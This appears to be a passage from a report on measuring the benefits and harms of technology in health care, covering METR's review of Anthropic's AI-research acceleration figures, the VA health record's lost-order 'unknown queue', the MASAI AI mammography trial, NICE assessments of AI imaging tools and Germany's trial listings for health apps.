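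METR judged in November that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The public sentence was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but it left readers thinking that Anthropic was comfortably below a threshold it might already have reached.

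The dispute involves the same choices of measure, assumptions and baseline as any benefits report. METR's separate assessment found that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On a combined index of many tests, the factor was 1.9, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests were. The baseline also matters, since a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 would make the later acceleration look larger. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reduced these findings to the company working around twice as fast as a year earlier.

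An evaluator could choose 1.1 or 2.9 to get the low or high number they wanted. A rule that depends on whether the figure is above or below 2 therefore gives a great deal of influence to whoever picks the assumptions.

Staff estimates do not settle the matter. In October, Anthropic's employees said in informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had earlier found the conclusion on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report inadequately supported, partly because it considered the staff survey behind it weak evidence.

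The 12 and the 2 may nevertheless be compatible. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model in which the two matter equally:

Rate of research = √(researchers' effective labour × computing power for experiments)

If labour becomes 12 times as productive and computing power stays the same, research goes about 3.5 times as fast. Better research is only one source of progress, along with larger training runs. If each had supplied half of past progress, overall progress would run at about 2.2 times the old rate. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which lowers the figure further. Cotra stresses how uncertain such estimates are, but they show how a bottleneck like the one Chen and Stratton found in code review could turn a large gain in individual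 workers' productivity into a much smaller one for the company.

There is no evidence that Anthropic deliberately misled the public, and its incentives were mixed. The company was preparing to sell shares, and investors might welcome news that its research was accelerating. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly named AI's growing role in building AI as a main concern. On 10 November, the company said in an amended filing for the share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

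Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic had a serious reason for them, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered, whereas the Department of Health's telehealth researchers had no such control over the headlines of 2011.

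## How harms were found: a veterans' record system and a mammography trial

In October 2020 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) switched on a new electronic health record system in Spokane, Washington. Six months later, radiologists in southern Sweden began using AI to help them read breast-screening mammograms. The VA wanted records that would follow patients out of the armed forces, and the Swedish researchers wanted to relieve overstretched radiologists. Staff in Spokane learned by accident that the system was losing doctors' orders, whereas the Swedish researchers had decided before enrolling anyone which harm they feared most and how they would count it.

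### Orders that nobody received

The VA bought its system from Cerner, which Oracle took over in 2022. The system was the department's fourth attempt in two decades to modernise its records, according to Harris (2026), *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, testimony to Congress by a GAO director. The VA's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), investigated one of the system's faults in *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue* (2022).

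When a doctor ordered a test or an appointment, the software listed every location at the hospital, although only some were set up to receive that kind of order. If the doctor picked a wrong one, the order appeared to go through, but the software sent it to a list called the "unknown queue" and the clinic or laboratory never received it. A VA briefing compared this to a post office stuffing undeliverable letters behind a bush. The old software would have warned the doctor and refused the order.

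Between October 2020 and June 2021, more than 11,000 orders at the Spokane hospital went astray in this way. Of these, 8,531 were for radiology and 2,512 for other services, such as follow-up appointments and heart tracings.

Patients had asked about scans that nobody had scheduled, and four days after the switch-on a radiology technician reported a lost order to the supplier. The next day the supplier's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders. But staff treated the losses as a technical fault and re-entered the orders. The VA did not start checking whether patients had been harmed until June 2021, after a patient-safety team had visited the hospital and ranked the queue among the three most serious of 60 concerns.

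A count of orders placed would not have exposed the fault, because it would have included the lost orders as successes. Only someone waiting for an order could notice that it hadn't arrived. Hospital staff could not open the queue, and until March 2022 they depended on a daily list from a supplier's employee.

The supplier's other customers had discussed the queue on an online help forum since 2014. Hospitals that know about it can check it daily, which is a reasonable way to catch misdirected orders. The inspectors found no evidence that the company had given the VA usable information about the queue before the system was switched on. The company said a VA leader had approved its use in January 2020, but that person told the inspectors they had not known it existed.

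### 149 events, not 149 patients

Clinicians reviewed 1,286 of the orders and identified 149 adverse events. A patient could have several lost orders, and one had 29, so these figures are not counts of patients.

| Severity | Events | VA definition |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 2 | Permanently reduced bodily function, disfigurement, or a need for surgery or inpatient care |
| Moderate | 52 | A longer hospital stay or a higher level of care |
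| Minor | 95 | No injury, longer stay or higher level of care |

In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist ordered a follow-up in four weeks for a homeless veteran who had screened positive for suicide risk, but nobody scheduled it. Six weeks after the first appointment, the patient called a crisis line with a plan for suicide, and a hospital outside the VA admitted them.

Reviewers identified no injury in almost two-thirds of the events, so 149 overstates the number of people the queue injured. But the classification can understate harm. One event in the "minor" group involved a patient with uncontrolled diabetes who waited 14 months for an appointment about treatment. Shortly before the appointment, a doctor diagnosed kidney disease caused by the diabetes. Nobody can tell whether an earlier appointment would have prevented the disease.

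The 149 events also can't be scaled up to all 11,000 orders. Most of the orders outside the review were probably for radiology, where some staff could find lost orders on a separate screen, so the rate of harm among those orders may have been lower.

The review took more than 1,000 hours of staff time, and monitoring the queue took another 165 hours over the following six months. A benefits report that compared only how long doctors took to enter an order would leave these hours out.

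### How officials described the harm

VA staff told the deputy secretary about the harm in November 2021 and the programme's executive director in December. The following April, the director told Congress that they did not believe there was "any evidence that it has harmed any patients". In June 2022 the director told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had found 522 that morning, at six medical centres, and 206 in May, so June was not the only time the count was far above that average.

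In reply to the inspectors' draft, the deputy secretary mainly blamed data-entry errors and asked for a baseline comparison with unfilled orders in the old system. The inspectors rejected the request because the old software would not have accepted these orders. That justifies blaming the new system for the lost orders, but the request had some merit because patients also waited too long before the switch. In one of the moderate cases, a patient with swollen legs had already gone about a month without an appointment under the old system. To know how many more patients waited too long because of the new system, the VA would have needed a count of overdue orders from before October 2020.

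The inspectors also changed some of their language after the VA had read the draft. They changed their description of the queue from "a dysfunction" to "an element", and replaced a statement that the software "failed to successfully deliver" orders with one that it delivered them to the unknown queue. They printed the main changes side by side with their comments, and said that none altered a finding. This resembles the log of requested changes that Greenhalgh and Russell recommended to evaluators, and it lets a reader see that the wording became milder while the count of 149 stayed the same.

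### Thirteen hospitals in six months

The VA introduced the system at four more sites in 2022 and halted the programme in April 2023, with one exception, because veterans and clinicians were dissatisfied. It resumed in April 2026. GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* reports that 13 hospitals switched over within six months and that the VA plans 26 more in 2027. The VA aims to finish about 170 by 2031.

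The estimated cost has also grown. Harris cites a 2022 estimate of $49.8 billion over the life of the system. Oliverio (2026), in *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B*, gives the VA's current figure as $56.5 billion and reports that auditors are still waiting for the records that support it.

Nextgov/FCW's *EHR restart was ‘phenomenal’ despite persistent challenges at initial sites* (2026) reports that the VA's secretary, Doug Collins, told lawmakers the restart had gone "flawlessly" but accepted that the first hospitals still had problems. Some evidence supports his optimism. VA officials told GAO that four Michigan hospitals were generally meeting performance targets, and took this to mean that the hospitals could serve veterans as well as before. But the VA had not finished its survey of users, and the targets would reveal another unknown queue only if one of them measured whether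 orders were carried out. In November, 11 of GAO's 18 earlier recommendations remained open.

Staff reports are still needed to find faults that nobody has thought to measure. *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a former Oracle employee's allegation that the company laid her off for warning that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could endanger veterans. This is one person's account, but if true, it would give other employees reason to keep quiet.

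### A trial designed to count missed cancers

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could make the second reading unnecessary for most women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readings.

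The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on the riskier images. If one mammogram in ten gets a second reading, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, which is 45% fewer. The trial found a 44% reduction, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

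This measure of the benefit is better than most in earlier sections because the researchers counted readings instead of asking radiologists to estimate their time. It is still a proxy for time, since readings differ in length. The benefit is also non-cash-releasing unless a programme spends less on radiologists, though the freed time should be easy to use where radiologists are scarce.

The obvious danger was that a single radiologist would miss cancers that a second would have caught. Nobody notices such a mistake on the day, because the woman gets a clear result. The trial's main outcome was therefore *interval cancers*, which are breast cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

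The mammography trial also had an earlier safety check. After about 80,000 women had been screened, the rate of cancers found with AI had to be above 3 per 1,000. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the rates at that point were 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. In the full trial they were 6.4 and 5.0, a 29% higher rate with AI, without a significant increase in false alarms.

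### Showing that a new method is not worse

Most trials test whether a new treatment is better than the old one. A result that is not statistically significant does not show that the two are equally good, because a small trial can miss a large difference. A health service that wants to save radiologists' time needs evidence that patients will not be worse off.

*Non-inferiority testing* provides that evidence by putting the burden of proof on the new method. Before seeing the results, researchers choose a *margin*, the largest worsening they are willing to accept. They then start from the assumption that the new method is worse by at least that much, and try to rule it out. The MASAI margin was 20%:

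Ratio = interval-cancer rate with AI ÷ interval-cancer rate without AI

AI is non-inferior if the upper end of the ratio's confidence interval is below 1.20

The results appeared in January 2026 in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
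| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI passed. The best estimate is 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women with AI, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 62 fewer to 32 more.

The result of a test like this depends heavily on sample size. With a quarter of the women and the same ratio of 0.88, the interval would have run from about 0.48 to 1.60, and AI would have failed the test. Researchers therefore cannot easily use a small trial to "prove" that a tool is safe, as they could if a non-significant difference were enough.

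MASAI would have failed with a margin of 15%, and a health service might reasonably object to accepting up to 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. A margin can sound stricter than it is. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's mammography software in the NHS, used a margin of 5% for specificity. The first radiologist to read each mammogram had a specificity of 95.2%, so the margin would have let it fall to about 90%, roughly doubling the false alarms from the first reading. The software's actual specificity was 94.3%.

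*MASAI RCT* (2026), a press release from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, announces a "12% reduction in interval cancer rate". That is the trial's best estimate, but the trial did not establish a reduction. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the researchers acknowledged that their study was too small to show that AI was better. The company also advertised 27% fewer aggressive cancers (43 cases against 59), but Gommers and colleagues reported those counts only descriptively.

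### What the trial leaves open

*Overdiagnosis* is the detection of a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. She then has surgery or other treatment she did not need, and she and her doctors will probably believe that it saved her. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The other 1.2 were either cancers that would have surfaced later or cancers that would never have caused harm.

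The sensitivity figure cannot tell the two apart, because it counts every cancer found at screening as a success:

Sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

If half of the extra 1.4 cancers were harmless, leaving them out would give 5.7 ÷ (5.7 + 1.55), or 79%, still well above the 73.8% without AI.

The expert panel thinks the extra cancers reflect a real benefit, since most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Another encouraging sign is that AI improved sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for *in-situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are a common source of overdiagnosis. But some small invasive cancers grow too slowly to cause harm. Later screening rounds would provide better evidence, because if AI was finding cancers early, the women screened with it should have fewer cancers at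 the next round.

The trial also covered one country and one AI system. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez notes that the readers had moderate to high experience, and that the researchers had no data on race or ethnicity and did not assess long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness. The expert panel cites non-randomised studies that also found higher detection, with rises of 17% and 18%. But the workload saving depends on replacing a second reading, so a country such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, would not get it.

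The software has also changed since MASAI, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study using data from Norway's screening programme, found that the newer version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. It found no difference for interval cancers. A programme that buys the newer version might therefore do better than MASAI, but it would need to check.

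Installing the same version at a new site can also cause problems. When the Google researchers ran their software at 12 NHS sites without letting it affect care, the mammograms differed enough from those in their earlier test that the researchers had to reset the threshold for flagging a woman. A silent trial like this can reveal the problem before it harms anyone.

### Why benefits are easier to count

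MASAI needed more than 100,000 women because serious harms are rare. A common rule of thumb shows how little a small study can exclude. If none of the patients in a study suffers a particular harm:

Highest plausible rate of harm ≈ 3 ÷ number of patients

A hospital that tries a tool on 300 patients and sees no serious harm can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1%. If it then uses the tool on 30,000 patients a year, up to 300 of them could be seriously harmed. The same 300 patients might be enough to measure a saving of several minutes each, because every patient contributes to the average.

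Harms also appear later than benefits. The time saved on a mammogram is visible the same day, but a missed cancer may take two years to appear, and overdiagnosis could take decades to measure. A project that reports its benefits after 12 months will count all of the time saved but little of the harm from missed cancers and overdiagnosis.

A harm may also show up in another organisation's records. The Spokane psychiatrist's order went missing at a VA hospital, but a crisis line and a hospital outside the VA dealt with the emergency. A mistake in a discharge letter may lead to a visit to a GP, who has no reason to connect the visit with the software that drafted the letter.

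Finally, a benefits register gives each promised gain an owner and a due date, but it makes no one responsible for unexpected harms. In Spokane, the supplier and the programme office regarded the queue as a normal feature, the deputy secretary blamed unfilled orders mainly on human error, and hospital staff spent their own time re-entering the orders. One hospital leader argued that the supplier should do the monitoring, because every extra hour of staff time reduced patients' access to care.

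The VA's safety staff scored each risk by its severity, its frequency and how hard it was to detect, so a fault that was easy to overlook moved up the list. The unknown queue scored as major, frequent and very difficult to detect, and therefore needed immediate action. The British guidance on benefits management does nearly the opposite, as it tells teams to leave out minor harms that are difficult to measure.

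The two cases also show why an evaluator needs more than one method. MASAI could measure missed cancers reliably because the researchers knew what to look for, but a trial with a fixed list of outcomes might never have found the unknown queue. The technician's report revealed the queue but not how many patients it had harmed. An evaluator needs a short list of feared harms, each with a baseline and a comparison group, and an easy way for staff and patients to report anything else.

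### What AI trials report

Few trials of clinical AI seem to look for harm as carefully as MASAI did. In 2022 Deborah Plana and colleagues reviewed 41 randomised trials of machine learning in health care. In 38 of them, researchers did not report the analysis of software errors that an international guideline for AI trials asks for. This is an imperfect measure of harm reporting, because researchers can report patients' deaths or complications without analysing the software's mistakes, and the guideline appeared in 2020, too late for some of the trials.

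The trials were also small, with a median of 294 participants. If half of the participants in a trial that size received care with AI and none of them came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 2%. Pooling many small trials could give a more precise estimate, but only if they had all recorded harms in the same way.

Routine monitoring has similar gaps, such as sepsis cases that alerts miss and errors that remain in notes drafted by AI scribes. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026), a blog post, reports that the Inspector General found the department's chatbots drafting clinical notes, while its patient-safety reporting had no category for AI. A nurse who spots an invented allergy in a note could still report it, but nobody could easily find and count all such reports. Adding a category to the form would take little work. To turn the count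 into a rate, the VA would also have to record which notes a chatbot had drafted.

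## How health technology assessment handles AI tools

Health technology assessment (HTA) weighs costs and savings against patients' health. In England it is mainly the job of NICE. The telehealth service failed to meet NICE's cost-per-QALY limit. NICE has since assessed many AI tools, and its method corrects several kinds of optimistic error but depends on evidence that suppliers often lack.

### One tool, four results

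Suppose a hospital buys software that helps radiologists read 10,000 scans a year and saves 3 minutes on each. The 500 hours saved are worth £30,000 at £60 an hour. The software costs £25,000, so the business case shows a gain of £5,000.

An HTA analyst would ask what the radiologists did with the time saved. If they put 40% of it to use, the benefit is 200 hours, worth £12,000, and the hospital loses £13,000. The analyst would then ask how the software affects patients. Suppose radiologists trust it too much and miss five more diagnoses a year, and each affected patient loses 0.2 QALYs. The total loss is one QALY, which the analyst values at £25,000. But the software might instead help radiologists catch five diagnoses they would have missed.

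| What the calculation includes | Result for the year |
|---|---|
| All the time saved, and the price | +£5,000 |
| Only the 40% of time put to use | −£13,000 |
| The same, with five more missed diagnoses | −£38,000 |
| The same, with five fewer missed diagnoses | +£12,000 |

Five diagnoses in 10,000 scans are easy to overlook, but if 100 of the scans show the disease, they amount to five percentage points of sensitivity. A study with 100 cases that finds a sensitivity of 80% has a confidence interval from about 72% to 88%. At £5,000 per point in this example, that is an uncertainty of about £40,000 in either direction, which is more than the software costs. Even if the hospital timed every scan precisely, it still might not know whether the software was a good purchase.

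### What NICE asks for

NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies*, first published in 2018, describes the evidence that buyers should expect on a digital tool's effectiveness and economic impact, with stricter demands for riskier tools. HTN's *NICE updates evidence standards framework to include AI and data-driven tech* (2022) reports that the revised version covers AI, including algorithms that keep changing, and identifies a smaller set of standards for early use. The framework does not assess individual products, so a hospital that already wants a tool may have to judge the tool's evidence on its own.

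NICE itself mostly assesses new digital tools through a faster process, which it launched in 2022 as *early value assessment* and now calls early-use assessment. Under NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, a committee asks whether a tool could plausibly meet a real need and offer value for money, and whether the NHS can manage the risks in the meantime. The committee can then let the NHS pay for the tool while the company gathers more evidence, restrict it to research, or reject it. The committee needs more confidence if the NHS would face large costs it could not recover.

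### Fracture detection: use it and collect evidence

In urgent care, a doctor or nurse usually reads an injured patient's X-ray first, and a radiologist or specially trained radiographer may not confirm the result for days or weeks. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) covers five products that mark possible fractures for the first reader. An external assessment group reviewed the evidence and built the economic model, and a committee made the recommendations.

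An assessment first defines which patients and staff it covers, when in the patients' care the tool is used, and what the tool is compared with. Here the comparison was urgent care staff reading X-rays without AI, with the radiologist's or radiographer's report as the correct answer. Because NICE sets the comparison before the review, a supplier cannot later choose one that favours its product. Describing the care pathway also limits the benefit that can be claimed. If a hospital's radiologists report on X-rays before patients go home, they already catch most of what the first reader missed, so the software adds less.

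The next step is to collect evidence on effects and harms. The group found 16 studies, none of them from urgent care in the UK. These are the main results for the share of fractures that readers caught:

| Product | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| BoneView | 61% | 74% |
| RBfracture | 74% | 83% |
| Rayvolve | 79% | 94% |
| TechCare Alert (read by radiologists) | 92% | 95% |

The key studies found no increase in false alarms. But clinical experts told the committee that unaided staff do better in practice than in these studies, where they usually saw an X-ray without the patient or the case notes. On the BoneView figures, the software would find an extra 130 of every 1,000 fractures. If staff normally miss only 3% to 10% of fractures, as other research suggests, even perfect software could find no more than an extra 100. In some studies the AI's own result had also been used to help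 decide the correct answer, a problem similar to the label leakage in the sepsis model.

The software changed reading times by only a few seconds, and sometimes lengthened them. A benefits register based on staff time would therefore have shown almost no benefit, although the tools may prevent harm.

The assessment group then modelled costs and QALYs for fractures of the wrist and hand, ankle and foot, and hip. It expressed the result as net health benefit:

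Net health benefit = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ value of a QALY)

The second term is the health that the NHS could have bought elsewhere with the money. If a tool gains 0.5 QALYs and costs an extra £5,000, and a QALY is worth £20,000, the net benefit is 0.25 QALYs.

Some of the modellers' assumptions worked against the software. They assumed that a missed fracture caused only pain until the patient came back two to four weeks later, but a delay can also mean a more complicated operation. They also assumed that a false alarm about a hip fracture would lead to unnecessary surgery, when doctors would normally order another scan first. For these reasons, the committee thought the model probably understated the value of finding fractures, even though the accuracy studies probably overstated how many more the software would find. The committee had no data to show which error was larger.

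The group tested uncertainty by changing its assumptions to see which ones altered the result. It assumed a price of £1 a scan, because some companies had not supplied one, and raising or lowering it by less than £3 made little difference. Experts put the cost of connecting the software to hospital systems at £1,200 to £120,000. At a hospital that takes 10,000 X-rays a year, the highest figure would add £2.40 a scan over five years, which is still less than £3. Only changes to diagnostic accuracy had a large effect. Three products had a positive net benefit, but in most cases the confidence interval included zero.

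Rayvolve had a negative net benefit in the model. The modellers took its accuracy from a study in which it raised many false alarms, and the accuracy of unaided readers from a different study. Its maker, AZmed, objected that the first study had tested an outdated version of the algorithm. A supplier can always make that objection, so it matters that the committee had another study of Rayvolve, with better results, before it accepted that the tool might be cost-effective.

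The committee allowed the NHS to use four of the products for two years while their makers collect evidence on accuracy, referrals, software failures and the consequences of missed fractures. It judged the risk to patients low because clinicians still make the decisions and a specialist checks the X-ray later. It restricted the fifth product, qMSK, to research because no study had compared staff with and without it.

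### Chest X-rays: research only

The software in NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023) does a similar job, but the committee reached a different decision. GPs send patients for a chest X-ray when symptoms might indicate lung cancer, and a shortage of radiologists can delay the report. The committee agreed that patients needed faster reports, but it found no evidence for ten of the 14 products it considered.

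The evidence on the other four mostly concerned the wrong patients or the wrong use. Only one study clearly covered people referred by GPs, and it compared software working alone with a specialist working alone, although the NHS would not use the software on its own. Patients in hospital tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to see. Most GP referrals are meant to rule cancer out, so false alarms matter more. If 100 of 10,000 patients referred by GPs had cancer and the software lowered specificity by two percentage points, hospitals would send 198 more people without cancer for a CT scan, which would cost the NHS money and cause some of them weeks of worry.

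Suppliers had also suggested that the software would save radiologists time. Neither of the two studies that measured reading time found that it did, and the committee thought the software might even add to the work. With so little evidence, the assessment group described the structure of an economic model but did not calculate a cost per QALY. That restraint is useful, because someone would soon have put a precise figure based on guesses into a business case.

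The two decisions are consistent. The fracture studies tested staff working with the software, and a second reader checks their work. For chest X-rays, the specialist using the software writes the final report, so nobody is due to check for a cancer that both miss. The committee saw the most promise in software that identifies normal X-rays, which would let specialists look at the others sooner. A British randomised trial, LungIMPACT, is testing whether AI shortens the time to a CT scan and a diagnosis.

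In June 2023, three months before the committee's research-only decision, the government announced a £21 million fund for AI diagnostics, with chest X-rays as one of its priorities, according to NICE. Hospitals that won money were to evaluate the software while using it, which is broadly what the committee asked of hospitals that already had it. But those evaluations began after the purchase had been announced, so a finding that the software did not help would embarrass the people who paid for it.

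### What changed in 2026

NICE has long treated £20,000 to £30,000 as the usual limit for the cost of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY). The government has raised the range to £25,000 to £35,000, but NICE applies the new range only in technology appraisals, which mostly concern medicines. NICE has proposed extending it to all its guidance and is waiting for the government to decide. Most AI tools go through the HealthTech programme, so the old range still applies to them.

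A higher range makes it easier to approve a tool that improves health at extra cost, and harder to approve one that saves money but harms patients. In the scan example, five missed diagnoses count as a £20,000 loss at the bottom of the old range and a £35,000 loss at the top of the new one.

A few AI tools will now be assessed like medicines. Under the National HealthTech Access Programme, the NHS will pay for selected technologies nationally if their appraisals are favourable. NICE chose AI that examines tissue samples for prostate and breast cancer as one of the first two topics, and ministers have referred chest X-ray software subject to further evidence. Because other AI tools will still be assessed differently, a QALY could be worth £5,000 more in an assessment of software that reads tissue samples than in one of software that reads X-rays of broken wrists.

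Early approvals have continued. pharmaphorum's *NICE backs five AI tools for bowel cancer screening* reports that the NHS can use five tools during colonoscopies for four years while it collects evidence. In October 2026 NICE published draft guidance recommending five AI tools that read prostate MRI scans, according to Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026). In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*, the urologist Prabhakar Rajan warned against treating promising results in spotting abnormalities as evidence that patients do better.

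*NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*, by Harmala, Unwin and colleagues, all of whom work at NICE, covers 236 digital products in 33 NICE evaluations since 2010. In 23 of the 27 topics with published guidance, NICE allowed early or routine use of at least one product. This high share does not prove that committees are lenient, because NICE selects promising topics and a committee can approve one product while rejecting the rest. But in 15 topics the committee listed evidence of effectiveness as an essential gap, so approval often means only that a tool might work.

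Suppliers and others would like NICE to give more weight to staff time. NICE reports that several respondents to a consultation on its methods said it should consider service capacity and efficiency explicitly alongside QALYs. Their argument is reasonable, because a faster scan can help the next patient in the queue. An assessor can include that benefit by estimating how many more patients the hospital will treat and how much their health will improve. If the assessor instead adds up the value of all the minutes saved, the assessment will again include the £5,000 gain from the scan example.

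### What economic studies leave out

NICE's committees can assess only a small share of the AI that hospitals buy, so many buyers rely on published economic studies. *Technological Maturity and Cost Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, found that most of the studies it covered reported savings or good value for money. Only 28% of the studies included the cost of implementing the tool, and 57% reported the cost of running it. In 63%, the tool was still at an early stage of development, with little testing in real care.

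Those missing costs include connecting the software to hospital systems, training staff and monitoring the tool after it goes live. In the scan example, a one-off cost of £50,000 spread over five years would add £10,000 a year. That would turn the headline gain of £5,000 into a loss of £5,000, even without considering how the radiologists had used their time.

Most economic studies are also forecasts. *Economic value of artificial intelligence in healthcare* reviewed 34 studies published between 2018 and 2025, of which 27 relied mainly on models. It found that the studies varied greatly in rigour and transparency. Modelling is unavoidable when benefits take years to appear, but if a modeller starts from a supplier's accuracy figures, any exaggeration in them will carry through to the final result.

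Van Kessel (2026) concludes in *A systematic review of economic evidence of artificial intelligence in healthcare* that the high-quality studies show a definite potential for good value, and that trials frequently find AI as good as current care or better. But the evidence does not support claims that AI will save hundreds of billions, which are similar to RAND's earlier forecast for electronic records.

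It is harder to establish who paid for these studies and whether that affected the results. *The Health Economic Case for AI in Radiology* set out to compare the quality and funding of economic models across types of AI device. Most of its authors work for Hardian Health, a consultancy. The clearest evidence on conflicts of interest still comes from the older reviews of decision-support software, which found that trials run by a product's developers succeeded far more often than independent ones. A reader can check for the same pattern by looking at who supplied the accuracy figures and who funded the analysis.

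### Germany's trial year for health apps

Germany has more experience than England of paying for digital health tools before their benefits are proven. Since 2020, German doctors have been able to prescribe approved health apps, known as DiGA, which the statutory health insurers pay for. An app whose maker already has good evidence gets a permanent listing. Other apps can get a provisional listing, initially for a year, while the maker runs a study comparing patients with and without the app. The apps mostly support treatment and do not read scans, but the arrangement closely resembles NICE's early-use approvals.

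*Provisional Listing of Digital Healthcare Applications Digas Improves Patients' Access to Healthcare* followed all 69 apps listed up to February 2025. Twelve were listed permanently from the start and 57 provisionally. Of the 38 provisional apps with a final decision, 28 proved their benefit and 10 left the directory.

By the end of 2025 there had been 74 apps, and 16 had gone, according to osna.fm's *Why Only One in Five Digital Health Tools Prove Their Worth*, which reports the insurers' figures. Sano Labs' *Why German Statutory Health Insurers Reimburse Digital Health Applications*, a company blog that quotes the app makers' association, puts the number of permanent listings at 48. The success rate depends on which apps are counted:

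| Group | Proved their benefit |
|---|---|
| Provisional apps with a final decision, February 2025 | 28 of 38 (74%) |
| All provisional apps, including those still waiting, February 2025 | 28 of 57 (49%) |
| All apps ever listed, end of 2025 | 48 of 74 (65%) |

The makers' association prefers a figure of about 70%, which covers provisional apps that finished their trial year. The insurers stress that fewer than one in five apps had proof of benefit on joining. Both figures are accurate, but the 70% figure is the better guide to how the trial year works. The insurers' figure shows how much they spent before anyone knew whether an app helped.

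The removals are the most reassuring part of the record because they show that the process can produce a negative result, unlike the NHS's request for successful Copilot case studies. About a quarter of the provisional apps with a decision failed. However, the makers run the studies themselves, and apps are judged on whether they improve care, with no limit on cost per QALY.

Makers have a reason to join early because they can set their own price in the first year, with or without proof of benefit. The six most expensive apps were all provisional, according to heise online's *Insurers critique high costs and low benefits of prescription apps*. Two of those six later had to leave because they could not show a benefit. The insurers' association, GKV-Spitzenverband, wants to pay only for apps with adequate proof and to apply negotiated prices from the first day. But small companies may not be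 able to afford a study without income from the app. *Built to Run but Stuck in First Gear* (2026) calls the provisional year a logical approach and notes that applying twice already burdens makers with little money. A low fixed price during the trial year, with a higher one after proof, would give the maker some income and a reason to finish the study.

### Too slow, out of date or too late to stop

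NICE's early assessments usually take about six months, according to Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025) in *NICE's early value assessment*. They work for a University of Exeter group that carries out these assessments, so they know the process well and have an interest in how NICE runs it. To work this quickly, reviewers may restrict their searches, use simple models and skip a formal check of each study's risk of bias. Suppliers often complain that assessment is slow, but for chest X-rays, the lack of studies has caused a much longer delay than the assessment did.

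Analysts can use *value of information* analysis to estimate whether a study is worth waiting for. Suppose the scan software is equally likely to produce the £12,000 gain or the £38,000 loss. On average it loses £13,000, so a hospital should not buy it. If a study revealed which result was true, the hospital would buy the software only if it produced the gain, and would be £6,000 a year better off on average. For 100 hospitals, the study would be worth up to £600,000 a year. Lovell and colleagues recommend considering this analysis, which NICE does not require.

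Another complaint, that software changes faster than guidance, is justified. Only two studies measured how well chest X-ray software detected lung cancer itself, and both tested Red dot, which is no longer on sale in the UK. The sepsis model and the software in the Swedish mammography trial both improved after researchers had tested them. An assessor can respond by naming the version it approves and requiring the supplier to test each new version on the same set of images, which the supplier must not have used for training. Clinical experts asked for a benchmark of this kind for chest X-rays, and NICE's committee agreed that a specialist group should develop one. Such a benchmark would detect a loss of accuracy but could not show how staff respond to the new version.

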